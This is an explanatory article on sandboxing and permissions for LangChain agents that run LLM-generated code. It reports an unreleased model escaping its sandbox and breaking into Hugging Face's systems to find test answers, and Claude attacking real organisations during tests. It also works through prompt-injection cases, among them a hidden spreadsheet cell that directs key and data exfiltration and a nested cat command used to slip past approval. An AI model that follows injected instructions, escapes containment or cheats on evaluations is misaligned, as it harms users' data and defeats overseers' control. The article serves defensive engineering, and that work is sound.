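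The steps LangChain took after July 2023 would not have protected users from the flaw in langchain-core. A developer can avoid PALChain by not installing langchain-experimental, or by leaving allow_dangerous_code off, but every LangChain application depends on langchain-core. Someone who streamed a chatbot's replies had no reason to look for a security notice about running code. Cyata says the missing escape went unnoticed for two and a half years, which dates it to around mid-2023. It was therefore probably already in LangChain's main package when the company published "Goodbye CVEs".

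## Chase and LangChain on permissions and sandboxes

Even with the security notices and the opt-in setting, generated code had all the powers of the application that ran it. LangChain's security policy, a page of its documentation, tells developers whose models can use files, web services or databases to grant only the permissions the application needs. NVIDIA had recommended this rule, known as least privilege, in 2023. The policy also tells developers to assume that a model may use any credential in every way the credential allows. For example, if a database password permits deleting data, they should assume the model may delete data. Because no defence is perfect, the policy recommends combining several, such as read-only permissions and a sandbox.

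The assumption about credentials is the most useful part because a developer can look up what access a password gives, even though nobody can predict how a model will behave.

LangChain gives three examples. A user may ask an agent to delete files or read confidential ones, so the developer should confine it to one directory and consider running it in a container, commonly used to separate a program from the rest of a machine. A user may ask an agent to write malicious data to an outside service, so the developer should give it a read-only key. A user may ask an agent to delete a database table, so the developer should limit its credentials to the tables it needs, preferably with read-only access.

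All three start with a user's request, but a web page or an uploaded file can carry the same instruction without the user knowing. The remedies still work then because they don't depend on who gave the instruction. However, read-only credentials only protect data from changes. An agent that can read a salary table can still reveal its contents to the wrong person, so limiting which tables it can read matters as much as preventing it from writing to them.

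### Inside the sandbox or outside it

A developer who uses a sandbox has to decide what to put in it. *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 10 February 2026) compares running the whole agent inside the sandbox with keeping the agent outside and running only its code there. The post covers sandboxes that act as a complete computer, such as containers and virtual machines.

A developer can run the agent inside the sandbox by installing it there and exchanging messages with it over the network. The agent has to call a language model, usually at an outside provider, so the API key for those calls must be in the sandbox too. A successful prompt injection can therefore make generated code read the key and send it to the attacker. Chase adds that an attacker could also copy the agent's code and prompts. Other drawbacks include having to rebuild the sandbox's software for every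 update, wake the sandbox before the agent can respond, and often write the communication layer. The advantage is that the agent works much as it does on a developer's laptop, with direct access to its files and libraries.

An agent outside the sandbox runs on the developer's server and sends code to the sandbox, which is typically rented from a company such as E2B, Modal, Daytona or Runloop. The API keys stay on the server, and injected code can reach only what is in the sandbox. The conversation history survives if the sandbox crashes. The developer can update the agent immediately, run several sandboxes at once, and pay for them only while code is running. The main drawback is delay, because every call to the sandbox crosses the network. The delays add up in tasks with many small steps, although a sandbox that keeps its files and variables between calls needs fewer calls.

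Chase does not recommend one design for every case. In his post, he suggests running the agent inside the sandbox when it depends closely on its environment, but on security he favours keeping it outside. This is partly because of an argument he quotes from Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, who reviewed the post. Campos argues that with the agent inside, "no part of your agent can have more privileges than the bash tool does". The bash tool runs the model's commands.

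Campos gives the example of an agent that can run commands and fetch web pages. If the agent runs inside the sandbox, the sandbox must allow internet access for the fetching tool, so any program the model writes can make unlimited web requests. This is true even if the developer restricted the tool to certain addresses, because generated code doesn't have to use the tool. If the agent runs outside, the fetching tool can have internet access on the server while the sandbox has none.

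Hiding the keys only partly solves this. Some providers offer a proxy, a program between the sandbox and the internet that adds the key to outgoing requests, so code in the sandbox never sees it. But generated code can send requests through the proxy as easily as the agent can. LangChain's *What is an AI sandbox?* (2026) therefore warns developers to keep the permitted destinations, request types and credentials narrow.

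### One injected instruction in three designs

Suppose a retailer's assistant analyses spreadsheets and can look up orders in the company database. A supplier sends a spreadsheet with a hidden cell containing an instruction to collect every file, key and customer record the model can reach and send them to an outside address. An employee uploads the spreadsheet, and the model follows the instruction. The table compares what the attacker gains if the retailer has not set up a proxy.

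| | Code runs in the application's own process | Agent runs inside a sandbox | Agent runs outside and uses a sandbox as a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything the application can read | The spreadsheet, plus the agent's code and prompts | The spreadsheet |
| Keys | Every key the application holds | The model key and the database password | None |
| Network | Everything the server can reach, including internal machines | At least the model provider and the database | Nothing, if the developer blocks access |
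| Database, read-only credentials | Code can read all permitted tables | Code can read all permitted tables | The model can read whatever the lookup tool returns |
| Database, full credentials | Code can also change or delete data | Code can also change or delete data | The model can also change or delete data if the lookup tool accepts such commands |

PALChain ran LLM-generated code in the application's own process. Read-only database credentials help, but that code can still search the server for a password that grants more access.

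Putting the agent in a sandbox protects the rest of the server, but the database is no safer, because the lookup tool and its password are now in the sandbox with the generated code. The retailer also can't block all network access, since the agent needs to reach the model. Even a short list of permitted addresses may leave a way for data to get out. Willison (2026), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", notes that Anthropic overlooked one such route through the file service of its own API.

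With the agent outside the sandbox, the generated program can access only the spreadsheet. But the hidden instruction is still in the model's prompt, and the model can call the lookup tool, which runs on the server with the database password. If the tool accepts any SQL command and has full credentials, the model can delete every order without running any code in the sandbox. Read-only credentials prevent this. If the tool accepts only an order number, the model can't request a deletion even when the tool has full credentials, though read-only credentials would still be a sensible precaution against a bug in the tool.

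Neither kind of credential stops the model from reading customer records through the tool. If the assistant can also send email, it can then email those records to the attacker, and the sandbox does not prevent this.

### What a sandbox leaves open

Deep Agents, LangChain's open-source software for building agents, supports both designs, and LangChain acknowledges these limits in its documentation. Someone who controls part of the agent's input can make the agent run any command inside the sandbox. Unless the developer blocks the network, the agent can also send data out through web requests or DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. LangChain's rule is "Never put secrets inside a sandbox", and it applies even to short-lived secrets. LangChain recommends keeping keys in tools that run outside the sandbox, or else using a proxy, and treating everything the sandbox produces as untrusted.

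LangChain's earlier advice was less strict. Trivedy (2025), in *Execute Code with Sandboxes for Deep Agents*, announced the sandbox feature with a sample script that copied a GitHub token and another service's key into the sandbox. Trivedy warned of prompt injection and suggested short-lived secrets and human approval, but the current documentation calls even a stricter version of those precautions "an unsafe workaround". The newer rule against putting secrets in the sandbox also conflicts with running the agent there, which the same documentation still offers as an option, noting that API keys "must live inside the sandbox". A developer can follow the rule and run the agent inside the sandbox only by using a proxy.

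LangChain says in its reference page for Deep Agents that the agent can do anything its tools allow, so developers must set limits in the tools and the sandbox and not expect the model "to self-police". LangChain misleadingly calls this a "trust the LLM" model. The approach extends the security policy's assumption about credentials to every tool. Deep Agents still includes an option that runs commands directly on the host machine without restrictions, so a developer can recreate PALChain's setup.

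Reusing a sandbox adds another risk, because the damage from one attack can persist into later tasks, as Verma (2026) warns in LangChain's guide *How to Choose the Right Sandbox for Your Agent*. LangChain's *Going to production* describes a similar risk when users share memory, since one user can plant instructions that another user's agent later reads. Separate sandboxes don't prevent this if they share any resource. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on agents in isolated sandboxes that changed each other's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared store of software packages.

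Sandboxes also fail. Willison recounts that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox during a cybersecurity test and then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. Anthropic checked its logs and found three incidents in which Claude had attacked real organisations during tests. Claude had not needed to escape in those cases, because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left internet access on.

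### Asking a person first

Some actions may need a person's approval because an agent can misuse tools it is allowed to use. *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025) discussed agents that respond to events, such as incoming email, without waiting for a user's message. Chase wrote that some actions are "dangerous" enough to justify hard-coding a review, in which a person approves the action, edits it or tells the agent what to change. His examples include updating a database and emailing an important client. If the model decided when to request a review, an injected instruction could make it skip the review.

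Chase wanted people involved to reduce the harm from mistakes, build trust and give agents feedback to learn from. He did not list defence against attackers as a reason. In a talk published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital as *LIVE*, he stressed that "ambient does not mean fully autonomous". For instance, he said a person should approve some of the refunds an agent gives customers, "definitely when it starts". That wording leaves room to drop the check later, which would be risky if the agent still reads emails from strangers.

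In *Two different types of agent authorization*, Chase (2026) connects human approval to whose credentials an agent uses. If an onboarding agent uses the credentials of whoever is talking to it, Alice can't use it to read Bob's private records. If it has fixed credentials, everyone who can message it gets the same access, so Chase suggests requiring human approval for dangerous or sensitive actions. Chase's own email agent, which has fixed credentials, checks Chase's calendar no matter who has written but needs approval to send an email or a calendar invitation.

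This fits Meta's rule, which LangChain cites, that an agent should not act unsupervised if it processes untrusted content, can access private data, and can change things or communicate with the outside world. Chase's email agent meets all three conditions. A stranger might get it to draft a message listing Chase's appointments, but Chase would have to approve the message before it was sent.

Giving an agent each user's own credentials is safer than giving everyone the same access. But it doesn't meet NVIDIA's stricter version of least privilege, because the agent keeps all of the user's access even while it reads a stranger's web page.

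LangChain warns in the Deep Agents documentation that a sufficiently creative attack can also get past human review. People who have to approve every command will probably start approving without reading, so developers are tempted to exempt commands that look safe. These exemptions have the same weakness as PALChain's filter. Willison describes an attack on an agent from the data company Snowflake that could run cat, a command that displays files, without approval. Instructions hidden in a code repository made the agent write a cat command with other commands nested inside it, which downloaded and ran the attacker's program. Willison prefers to assume that an agent's commands can do anything their process is allowed to do, and LangChain's security policy makes a similar assumption about credentials.

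### LangSmith Sandboxes

LangChain also sells sandboxes as part of LangSmith, its platform for testing, monitoring and deploying agents. LangChain's *Introducing LangSmith Sandboxes* (2026) announced a private preview on 17 March, five weeks after Chase's post on the two designs. Talbot's *Everything we shipped at Interrupt* (2026) announced the general release on 14 May. The product includes a proxy that keeps keys out of the sandbox, along with lists of permitted and forbidden internet domains.

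Each LangSmith sandbox is a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to the hardware. Containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, so code that exploits a flaw in that kernel can escape the container. *Give your agent its own computer* (Ru, 2026) cites Copy Fail, a flaw that let a 732-byte Python script take full control of every major Linux distribution going back to 2017. Inside a microVM, such a script would control only the microVM's own kernel, and the attacker would need another flaw to reach the host. Verma adds that a microVM avoids the overhead of a full virtual machine for each sandbox.

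This is a good reason to prefer microVMs for code that strangers can influence, but Ru overstates the case by writing that a container boundary "is not an isolation boundary". LangChain's security policy still suggests containers, Chase counted them as sandboxes in his February post, and a container had protected Auto-GPT in the study by Liu and colleagues. Ru's other example, the Shai-Hulud worm that infected more than 500 JavaScript packages in September 2025, isn't a reason to prefer microVMs specifically, because an agent that installed an infected package in a microVM would still expose any secrets stored there.

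LangChain has a commercial interest in this advice, and Verma's guide to choosing a sandbox ends by recommending LangSmith's. Chase's reviewers included people from E2B and Runloop, which also sell sandboxes. But the technical advice has support from outside the company. In November 2026, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three sandbox servers that keep the agent outside the sandbox and run only its code inside, with an optional proxy that limits network access and hides keys.

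The commercial interest matters more for the question of how many agents need a sandbox. Ru concedes that a sandbox is "overkill" for an agent that never runs generated code and only calls services with fixed formats, such as one that searches documents and returns citations. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, the hosts asked Chase whether every agent would get a sandbox. He was fully convinced that agents should have access to some kind of file system, but only "maybe 90 percent there" on running code, and thought that agents doing repetitive work might need it less.
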